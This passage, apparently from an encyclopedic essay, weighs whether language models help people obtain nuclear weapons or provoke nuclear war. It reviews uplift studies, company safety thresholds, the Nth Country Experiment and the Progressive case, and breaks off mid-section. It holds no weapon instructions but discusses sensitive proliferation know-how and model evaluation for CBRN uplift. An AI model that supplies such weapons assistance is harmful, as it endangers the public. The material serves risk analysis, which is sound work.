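# Language models and the risk of nuclear weapons acquisition or nuclear war

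## Background: nuclear weapons, nuclear crises and language models

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022, made such systems familiar to the public. Technology leaders have since warned governments that people with hostile aims might use them to develop dangerous weapons. With nuclear weapons, the worry is that someone might use a model to get a bomb, or to push a government that already has bombs towards using them, for instance by feeding that government false reports in a crisis.

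Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to those who do not have them. Skeptics argue that language models add little to this risk because they lack secret knowledge, make things up, and cannot supply hands-on skill or material. It is much less clear that these arguments apply to attempts to start a nuclear war, since deceiving a government about an attack requires no uranium.

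### What a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a country has to produce them in costly industrial plants. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Terrorists’ Nuclear Capabilities*, calls getting the material the most difficult step. A weapons programme also needs a workable design, specialised equipment, experts from many disciplines, and people who can work safely with radioactive material and high explosives. Some of their skill is tacit knowledge, which is gained through practice and can't be fully written down.

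All this takes years, even for a government. Iraq worked on a bomb through the 1980s and failed to build one, despite having ample money, good infrastructure and a dedicated research team. When UN inspectors dismantled the programme in 1991, they found that it was probably still up to three years away from having enough highly enriched uranium. The Council on Foreign Relations cautions, however, that a crude, bulky device would be far easier to build than the compact and reliable warheads in the American arsenal. This is one reason governments take the possibility of a terrorist bomb seriously.

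*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) divides a weapons programme into five stages: research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the study, which drew on a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with weapons experts. A programme has to complete all five stages, so help with one, however good, still leaves the other four to complete.

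A "dirty bomb" uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material and, unlike a nuclear weapon, produces no nuclear explosion. According to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civilian nuclear material, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the explosive itself would do more harm. Contamination might reach a few blocks or miles. The blast of a nuclear bomb is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's, but a dirty bomb can still frighten people and leave a city with an expensive cleanup.

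The materials for a dirty bomb are also far easier to get, because hospitals, construction sites and factories use radioactive sources every day. When the militant group ISIS overran the Iraqi city of Mosul, it gained access to a cache of cobalt-60, a strongly radioactive metal that cannot fuel a nuclear explosion. For this reason the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by the US Congress, rates a dirty bomb as a more likely terrorist weapon than a nuclear bomb, though a far less deadly one. AI companies' safety policies usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one abbreviation, CBRN. A finding that a model gives some help with "radiological or nuclear" threats could therefore refer to either kind of device, although a nuclear bomb is far harder to build.

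### Who has the weapon, and who has tried to get it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the usable warheads. North Korea, the newest nuclear-armed state, has perhaps 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

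Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. Those ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, whose apartheid government secretly built a small number of bombs and dismantled the whole programme before the transition to democracy in 1994. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* lists Sweden, Australia, Brazil and South Korea among the countries that once pursued the bomb and gave up. Bajema and Zarka emphasise that technical ability is not enough, because a government also has to want the weapon and accept the possible consequences of pursuing it.

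Iran currently worries inspectors more than any other state. The Arms Control Association classes it as a threshold state, one that has developed the capacities needed to build a weapon, though Iran maintains that it does not intend to build one. American intelligence agencies had concluded by 2007 that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to make nuclear weapons eventually if it chose to. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged most of its uranium enrichment plants. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, return to the bombed facilities or see another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it had declared in 2025. The dispute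 is mainly about plants, uranium and access to them, and much less about what Iranian scientists know.

A non-state actor is a group or person acting without the authority of a government, such as a terrorist organisation. None has built a nuclear weapon, and the known attempts did not get far. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to mine uranium, hire Russian nuclear scientists and buy Russian nuclear technology. Al Qaeda tried to buy weapons and material from several sources, and worked on a design.

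The National Academies committee that reviewed these cases pointed out that states control almost all the weapons, fissile material and design expertise. A terrorist group would therefore need a state to help it, a state's controls to fail or a state to collapse. The committee foresaw no imminent attack with a nuclear weapon, but thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing. It also warned against distinguishing too sharply between states and non-state actors, because governments use armed groups as proxies and sometimes lose control of them, as Russia did with the mercenary Wagner Group in June 2023.

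### How a nuclear war could begin

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. How it might happen again is partly guesswork, but analysts have sorted the possibilities into a few kinds.

One path to nuclear war is deliberate attack. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes preventive war, in which a state strikes a rival to stop it from becoming a nuclear danger later, from preemptive war, in which a state strikes because it fears its rival is about to attack or sees a large advantage in going first. Fear is a major cause of preemptive war, since a government that would never choose nuclear war in calm conditions might still start one if it believed it would otherwise be hit first.

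Escalation is a step in a conflict that makes it more violent or brings it closer to nuclear use. A conventional war can turn nuclear when one side fears losing, or thinks the enemy is about to destroy its forces or cut its leaders off from them. In a short conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. Both governments then took steps to avoid further escalation, according to SIPRI.

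A war could also begin by mistake. Leaders may launch because warning systems report an attack that is not happening, or because they receive bad information or faulty analysis. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Time is short in such cases because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, doubts that leaders in the more authoritarian nuclear states will receive accurate data in a crisis.

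Officers below the national leadership can also make this mistake. Bunn (2022), a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, describes what happened on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, and their crews did not know that the submarines carried nuclear weapons. The temperature on B-59 was well over 100 degrees Fahrenheit, and the crew had no way to reach Moscow. The officers thought that war had begun, but they surfaced without firing.

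Finally, a third party, either a state or a terrorist group, might provoke a war between others. Some strategists call this catalytic war, although the National Academies committee uses that term for a nuclear response to a mortal threat from non-nuclear weapons. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a group that works on reducing nuclear risk, describes how North Korean provocations could draw Washington and Beijing into a confrontation through their commitments to allies. An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2016) listed misinformation, jihadi provocation, miscalculation and rogue launches as ways in which India and Pakistan could end up in a nuclear war that neither government planned. The National Academies committee names ISIS, and American groups that hope to hasten the collapse of society, as movements that seek retaliation to set off a wider war.

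These routes overlap. A provocation works best when the victim misreads who is behind it, and a false warning is far more dangerous during a conventional war than in peacetime. Someone trying to exploit these routes would need the right people to believe them briefly, which is a very different task from producing fissile material.

### How a language model works

Language models are built with machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The examples are text, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software cuts the text into short pieces, roughly words or parts of words. For any passage, the model calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. After "The first nuclear test took place in New", it should give "Mexico" a high probability and "Zealand" a low one. During training, the model makes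 an enormous number of these predictions. After each batch, the billions of numbers inside the model are adjusted slightly so that the piece that came next in the text would have received a higher probability. To write an answer, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar. A model that can continue a physics textbook, for example, has to reproduce the physics in some form. But a model trained only to predict text may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further. They show it examples of good answers, adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, and give it mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. At this stage they also train it to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons.

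The prediction step does not check whether a sentence is true. True statements are often the most likely continuation because writers have repeated them many times, but where the training text contained little on a subject, a model can produce something that only sounds right, such as the title of a report that does not exist. This is fabrication, which many people call hallucination. Users who know the subject may catch it. Bajema and Zarka expect users without that knowledge to struggle to do so, and they think this limits what less skilled groups could do with publicly available models.

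A model's training data ends at some date and mostly lacks whatever was secret or unpublished then. Developers can give the model more information in several ways. A search tool lets it query the web and read the results. In document retrieval, a separate program searches a chosen collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. This can reduce fabrication, and it means that what a model can discuss depends on its user's documents as well as its training data. An organisation with enough specialised data can also retrain the model on it. Bajema and Zarka think that advanced states are best placed to do this for weapons work, because they have the experts, the computing power and the restricted data, while terrorist groups and poorer states would probably have to make do with public tools.

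An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its instructions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program. The software executes the command and returns the result as text, and the model then decides what to do next. This loop can run for hours, and many agents can divide a job among them.

Language models can now do much more than repeat or rearrange what they have read, although people commonly pictured them in 2023 as chatbots that did only that. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems are new each year, so the models could not have just recalled the solutions. Agents have also become ordinary working tools. Claude Code, an agent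 from Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, can read the files of a software project, change them, run tests and use the results to correct its work.

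## What counts as help, and the argument that models cannot give it

A language model can explain how nuclear fission works, but so can an encyclopedia. Whether the model helps anyone get a weapon depends on what that person could have done without it. Uplift is the person's chance of success with the model minus their chance with the other tools they already have.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way, comparing a non-expert who has a model with a non-expert who has only public tools. By this standard, an alarming answer from a model proves little on its own, because a search engine might have led to the same information.

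Other people use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a guide to experiments that compare people given an AI system with people who go without, lists several meanings. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word in connection with harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next. The guide also notes that "uplift" suggests a gain, although the effect of giving people AI can be zero or negative. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, an AI system gave volunteers false details about the laboratory's equipment, which confused them considerably.

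The claim "this model gives uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies who is using the model, for what task, and compared with what.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The same clear, correct, textbook-level answer from a model to a physics question helps some people more than others. It is a real help to someone whose only alternative is a search engine and links of mixed quality. It saves an afternoon for someone with a good university library. Someone whose colleague has worked on the problem for twenty years may gain nothing, because the colleague can also look at what they are doing and notice the mistake.

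Most experiments use the internet as the baseline. An early OpenAI study of biological threats, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, used it with 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a larger study with the same baseline, with 527 participants across all four CBRN categories. Some planned an attack with a search engine, some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and some planned with the search engine and then revised their plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped to write.

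The 135 people in the nuclear part had taken at most two courses in nuclear science. They had to plan how to smuggle nuclear material across a border, but not how to build a bomb. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it. The nuclear plans did not meet this standard. Yet the graders judged that 26 per cent of the nuclear plans made with the model gave expert-level instruction, comparable to the teaching of someone with a relevant PhD.

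These results are compatible because one compares the model with an expert teacher and the other compares it with a search engine. The model did well fairly often by the first standard, but it did not improve the plans enough over the search engine to count. Graders applied the expert-level rating only to plans made with the model, so the study cannot show how many of the search-engine plans would also have earned it. Because the task was smuggling, the result also does not show whether the model could help with weapon design.

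The internet baseline also keeps changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that AI now writes some of what they find. People in the group without a model may therefore get AI help anyway. They can also use a commercial chatbot at home. Both problems shrink the measured difference between the groups, even if AI is helping everyone a great deal.

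Some companies have dealt with this by fixing the baseline at a date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic background in science or engineering to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The test compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". The company assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. It acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as its baseline.

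If a company compares each new model only with what is already on the market, it could release ten models in a row, find each time that the new one adds very little, and end up with a model far more useful than anything available before the first. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to catch this accumulation, because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating in total. But nobody can now test volunteers with the internet as it was in 2023, so the answer depends partly on judgement.

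Anthropic used this baseline from October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still mentions the best AI models of 2023 as a point of comparison, but only in a footnote about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The score for the AI alone has become more important with agents. If an agent does as well by itself as with a person helping, the person's lack of skill no longer limits what the pair can do.

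### Novices, experts and intent

Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help given to novices. They call help that lets skilled people do more than they could before "raising the ceiling". Both fit the broader definition of uplift, but they call for different baselines. A novice without the model would use a search engine, whereas a weapons scientist would have a team of colleagues, specialised software and years of unpublished results. Researchers who test a chatbot on students therefore learn almost nothing about what a government programme would gain from it.

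In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with expert teams. Its working definition covered only biology and had no nuclear equivalent. To meet it, a model would have to raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class bioweapons team.

Many of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. Experts may face limits too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models how AI might affect the spread of the bomb, assumes that design work speeds up quickly, while physics and how fast a country can produce material set hard limits on the whole project.

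Capability is also different from intent. Bajema and Zarka complain that much of the writing on AI and weapons looks only at what people could do, even though few groups have ever had both the means and the wish to build weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group that considers a nuclear project will compare it with conventional weapons, which are much easier to get, use and control, and most such groups stay with methods they know.

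Intent and capability can affect each other, so asking only what a model adds to capability can miss part of its effect. A project that looks more likely to succeed may attract people who would otherwise not have tried. A model that makes a hopeless project look feasible could also attract them, although it would mostly waste the group's time.

### Stewart's framework

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, turned these concerns into a set of questions. Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Washington, asks:

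- Can the model produce anything relevant to these weapons at all?
- Does it play a new role, or does it only repackage information that is already online? In particular, can it pass on tacit knowledge?
- Would it be reasonable and proportionate to stop it from producing this output?
- Do laws such as export controls prohibit the output?
- How practical is it to control the output, given that anyone can download open-source models?

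The question about repackaging is the one about uplift. The last three concern what to do about a model that does help.

Stewart also names five kinds of assistance: brainstorming a production process, giving technical assistance, writing code to evaluate designs or simulate processes, designing parts, and sending parts out for manufacture. He thought brainstorming would add little to what books and the web already offer, so restricting it would usually be disproportionate. He expected writing code to help more. Models in early 2024 could not yet produce working engineering designs.

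How much repackaging matters is disputed. Stewart treats it as the opposite of a new contribution. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model could be dangerous without providing new information, if it reduces the time, skill or judgement that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. The disagreement is partly about deadlines, because someone who could in principle assemble the information alone, given unlimited time, might not finish within a year.

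### A large gain in knowledge, a small gain in risk

Help with one part of a weapons programme can greatly improve that part while only slightly raising the chance that the programme succeeds. Suppose a group needs three things to get a bomb: knowledge, fissile material, and an organisation that can stay together and do the work. If these are independent, meaning that having one does not change the chance of having another, the chance of success is the three chances multiplied together.

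In an invented example, a group has a 0.2 chance of getting the knowledge, a 0.001 chance of getting the material and a 0.1 chance of building a working organisation. A model then raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 0.8 and changes nothing else.

| | Knowledge | Material | Organisation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2 in 100,000 |
| With the model | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 8 in 100,000 |

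The model has made success four times as likely, raising the chance from 2 to 8 in 100,000. Someone told only that the chance quadrupled, or only that it rose by 6 in 100,000, will probably get the wrong impression. Even perfect knowledge would raise the chance only to 10 in 100,000, while making the material ten times easier to get would raise it to 20 in 100,000 without any model.

A small absolute rise may still matter, because one success would do enormous harm and because the figures describe a single attempt, while a public model is available to everyone who tries.

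The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which may not hold if a state sponsor supplies both a group's material and its organisation. Suppose that the one group in a thousand that obtains material always has a working organisation as well. The factor of 0.1 then drops out, and the language model raises the risk from 20 to 80 in 100,000. But if the sponsor also lends the group its weapons scientists, the group already has the knowledge, and the risk is 100 in 100,000 with or without the model.

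Knowledge can also raise the other chances. A group that understands what it needs is harder to swindle and wastes less effort. If the model in the original example also doubled the chances of getting material and of building an organisation, the risk would be 32 in 100,000 instead of 8.

Separate attempts can also influence one another, as when a government starts a programme because its neighbour has one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* treats decisions to seek the bomb as independent events that occur at a given rate, but states that real decisions are not independent.

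The calculation is very different for a government that already has enriched uranium and a functioning programme. Its chances of having the material and the organisation are close to 1, so almost any improvement in its chance of having the knowledge raises its overall chance of success by nearly as much. However, its own scientists probably know a lot already, so the model has less to add.

### The skeptical argument

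The case for doubting that language models help people get nuclear weapons has four premises:

1. The necessary knowledge is secret, so models have not learned it.
2. Models fabricate what they do not know.
3. Nobody can supply hands-on skill or fissile material as text.
4. A model therefore adds little to the sources people already have.

The fourth point, the claim about uplift, is a conclusion from the other three. Parts of the argument appear in company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the information and expertise behind a working nuclear weapon as significant and classified, and lists fissile material and specialised equipment among the physical barriers. Bajema and Zarka make versions of all four points, though they expect some of the limits to weaken as AI improves. Stewart thought in 2024 that it would be "foolhardy" to rely on a model for any safety-critical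 task, but he warned that such limitations might disappear, perhaps rapidly.

Secrecy and fabrication are both reasons to think that a model barely raises the chance of getting the knowledge needed for a weapon. The two are connected, because models fabricate most on subjects with little training text. If much of the necessary knowledge turned out to be public, models would probably also make fewer mistakes about it.

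The point about skill and material would hold even for a model that knew every secret and never made anything up, which is why perfect knowledge still leaves the risk in the example at 10 in 100,000. To show that the absolute risk is large, a critic would have to show that models help with more than knowledge, or that some of the people using them already have the other things a weapon requires. The most likely gap in the argument is organisation. Much of the work of running an organisation, such as planning, budgeting and correspondence, is done in text, and none of the premises is a reason to think a model could not help with it.

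The argument also assumes that scattered public information is about as useful as the same information assembled and explained. The smuggling study gives this some support, since people with a model did not do materially better than people with a search engine. But the study tested one model on one task, and its participants were novices.

Better evidence may be hard to get. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Outsiders therefore find it equally hard to prove or disprove that a model contains important information.

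All four premises are about getting a weapon, not about provoking a war between countries that already have nuclear weapons. Fabrication makes a model a worse engineering adviser, but it may be useful to someone trying to write a convincing false report.

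## Can a model know what is secret?

Anthropic had announced a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations, to help keep Claude from assisting with nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), an article in the magazine WIRED, examined whether the plan would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, called it security theatre and put the first premise bluntly. According to the institute's summary of her answer, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

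*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models, cannot solve tasks that lie outside their training data. It also calls it an "unproven hypothesis" that more computing power brings new and unforeseen abilities. If the paper is right, there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen sensitive data to develop nuclear weapons expertise.

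This argument requires three claims to be true: that the knowledge needed to design a weapon is secret, that the model never saw it, and that the model could not work it out. People often treat these as one claim, but the evidence for each is different.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two young physicists to design one from public sources. Four countries had the bomb, China was about to test one, and American analysts worried about the "Nth country", whichever government might be next. The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

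The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, has collected the surviving files. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrows might reveal something. Their goal was a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned.

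In April 1967 Dobson and Selden submitted their design for a hypothetical test. They believed the design was credible without a real test. They then toured government agencies to brief officials. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, did not tell them how they had done until after their last talk there. Dobson remembered him saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

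Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, drew the usual conclusion from the Nth Country Experiment, that three physicists with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the evidence is too thin for that. Wellerstein (2012) pointed out in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that two Livermore reviewers had checked the design with computer programs the physicists did not have, and got different results. The reviewers thought no one should be confident about the expected size of the explosion. Government censors blacked out most of the rest. Wellerstein's hunch was that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, well short of the Hiroshima bomb.

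Some of the records that the National Security Archive published in 2025 support the more alarming reading. Frank, who had edited the report containing the reviewers' criticisms, called the experiment a success when he introduced the classified briefings. A State Department notice called the design workable, though its author had only heard a briefing. A bomb built to the design would probably have exploded, but nobody outside the government can say how powerful the explosion would have been.

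Even a clear success would not have shown that just anyone could do it. When somebody at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have managed, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They never saw a secret document, but they had help from people who knew the secrets, which an outsider would lack. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe a test and send it through an intermediary to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back.

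The experiment is weak evidence about terrorists as well. The physicists were designing for a small state, and they deliberately took the harder of two approaches, partly because it was more interesting. They said they could have finished the simpler one much sooner. A terrorist group would have no reason to choose the harder approach for its interest, and Wellerstein notes that such a group could be satisfied with a far smaller explosion than a government would want. The physicists also produced only a paper design, and building a weapon takes material and practical skill too.

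Much of what the physicists needed was in the libraries of the 1960s. A language model is trained on far more books, articles and web pages than three people could read in three years, but it doesn't have the physicists' panel of anonymous bomb designers. Censors removed the bibliography from the released report, so the list of public works that the physicists found useful is still secret. The government evidently thinks that knowing which public facts matter is worth protecting too.

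### The Progressive case

In 1979, the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop The Progressive, an American magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Hydrogen bombs are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945 and much harder to design. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for the article, and said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government argued that public facts can become dangerous when somebody puts them together.

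Judge Robert Warren granted the request in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public realm. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that, as far as he could tell, scientists outside the government's weapons programmes did not know them. Warren also gave weight to Morland's ability, since writing the article had required enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and make educated guesses.

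Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, because it could save the country from exploring blind alleys. He did not think that readers could build one in the basement, since that would take a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. As an example, he cited French physicists working on the nuclear chain reaction in the late 1930s, who left a simple idea out of their equation. No other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

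The injunction lasted only months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that physicists at Argonne, another government laboratory, wrote to a senator identifying published sources that already revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped the case after a second letter, by a private citizen named Charles Hansen, was also published. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November 1979.

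Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the information had been secret before Morland assembled it. Bethe thought it had been, while the Argonne physicists pointed to sources suggesting otherwise. Both could have been right in a sense, if the pieces were in print but hardly anyone could have recognised them. The case also did not prove that the article would have helped any country. The judge thought it "could possibly" do so, based on sworn statements from experts who disagreed.

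The case also shows that "secret" can mean two things. Information can be legally secret, so that people can be punished for communicating it, even when it is in a newspaper archive. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, think that American law could well treat a model's answer as restricted even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. Khlaaf's argument depends on the other meaning, information that is hard to get. By that standard, the basic principles of weapon design have not been very secret for decades, while the detailed results of weapons programmes mostly remain secret.

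### What the model has seen

The second claim, that those detailed results are missing from the training data, is probably true for the great majority of classified documents. Governments keep them on closed networks, and AI companies train mostly on text they can collect or buy. But some sensitive information has become public. The Nth Country physicists found possible security leaks in the open literature of the 1960s, and anyone collecting old newspapers in bulk might pick up the Argonne letter without knowing what it was.

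Khlaaf and her co-authors write mainly about personal data, which they say AI companies have been unable or unwilling to remove from training sets. That is a reason to doubt that companies could keep nuclear secrets out. Nuclear secrets should in one way be harder to remove, because a company's staff know what a telephone number looks like but generally have no right to know which statements about nuclear weapons are classified.

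This makes the claim difficult for anyone to check, because the company doesn't know the secrets and the government, which does, doesn't have the company's training data. Anthropic says it asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile and for countering proliferation, to help assess its models because nuclear information is so sensitive. Officials can question a model and see whether anything classified comes out, but failing to get a secret out doesn't prove that the model doesn't contain it. They also probably couldn't publish a list of any secrets they found.

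Even if Khlaaf is right that Claude has never seen a nuclear secret, the classifier could still be useful, because public information can be worth blocking too. A government wanted to block Morland's article, for example, although he had found everything in it in public sources. Khlaaf could fairly reply that a search engine will also find public facts. But that is the separate objection about uplift, which a model's lack of secret training data doesn't settle.

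### Whether a model could work it out

Later evidence has undermined the claim Khlaaf and colleagues made in October 2024 that models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or for that problem.

Larger results followed in October. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had settled only the two-dimensional case. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the proof depended on a new auxiliary equation. At the same time, the company published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain computing problems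 are. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true, so the training text would have pointed the model towards the wrong answer.

Someone defending Khlaaf could say that these results were not outside the training data, because models have read a great deal of mathematics and their proofs may combine known ideas in new ways. This has some support. One mathematician who discussed the May result in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* had recognised very similar ideas in the literature, which the model had not credited. But accepting this defence means giving up most of the original argument. If a new proof of a famous conjecture counts as being within the training data because the ideas it combines were there, then a good deal of weapons physics may count too, since the ideas behind it are in textbooks and journals.

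People have already designed nuclear weapons, which gives a model an advantage it lacks on open problems in mathematics. Dobson said his team's big advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, was knowing that a bomb could work. A model trying to reconstruct a 1940s design would have the same advantage, plus eighty years of published physics. Judge Warren's story of the French physicists suggests that a single missing idea can delay a whole field, and models have become good at supplying missing ideas.

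It is much less clear that a model could tell whether its design was right. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check a proof line by line, and the proof of the local smoothing conjecture had passed that check a day after the models produced it. Earlier in October, OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of these. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. The failure rate is low, and repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, but people could find those errors only because anyone with the right training can read a proof and look for gaps.

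Nobody can check a weapon design that way. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since the 1940s has been gaining confidence that it will work as expected. The Americans and Soviets got their confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to calibrate their equations. This is probably why Livermore's reviewers could find fault with a design its three designers believed in. The designers were clever and had read widely, but they didn't have the laboratory's programs.

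Khlaaf's argument is strongest when applied to the results of those explosions, because they are measurements. A sufficiently good reasoner can derive a theorem from its assumptions, but to know how a particular material behaved in a particular test, someone has to measure it or get the measurement from someone who did. More reasoning may narrow the range of possible answers, and sometimes theory narrows it a lot, but a model that has never seen the measurement cannot be sure of the number.

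According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, designers can increasingly use simulations for work that once took full-scale tests, often with software that anyone can buy or download. Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that simulating a specific weapon from first principles was "not really in the cards". Computers have improved enormously since, but a faster computer doesn't replace missing measurements. Only people with access to the secret measurements can tell how many of the important ones have reached the open literature, and they are not allowed to disclose this.

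How much this matters depends on who is asking. A government that plans to deter its enemies needs weapons it can trust. It could test one, but that would probably reveal its programme, because the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty listens for explosions through the ground, the air and the sea. A terrorist group may be content with a device that might work, but if it had only enough material for one weapon, it could not learn from a failure and try again.

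Khlaaf and her colleagues therefore state the third claim too strongly. Models can reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for them, and it would be unwise to assume that weapon design principles are an exception. But a model on its own probably can't give a designer the confidence that comes from experiments.

### Public facts, state archives and stolen papers

There are also ways to get useful nuclear knowledge out of a model that has neither seen a secret nor worked one out.

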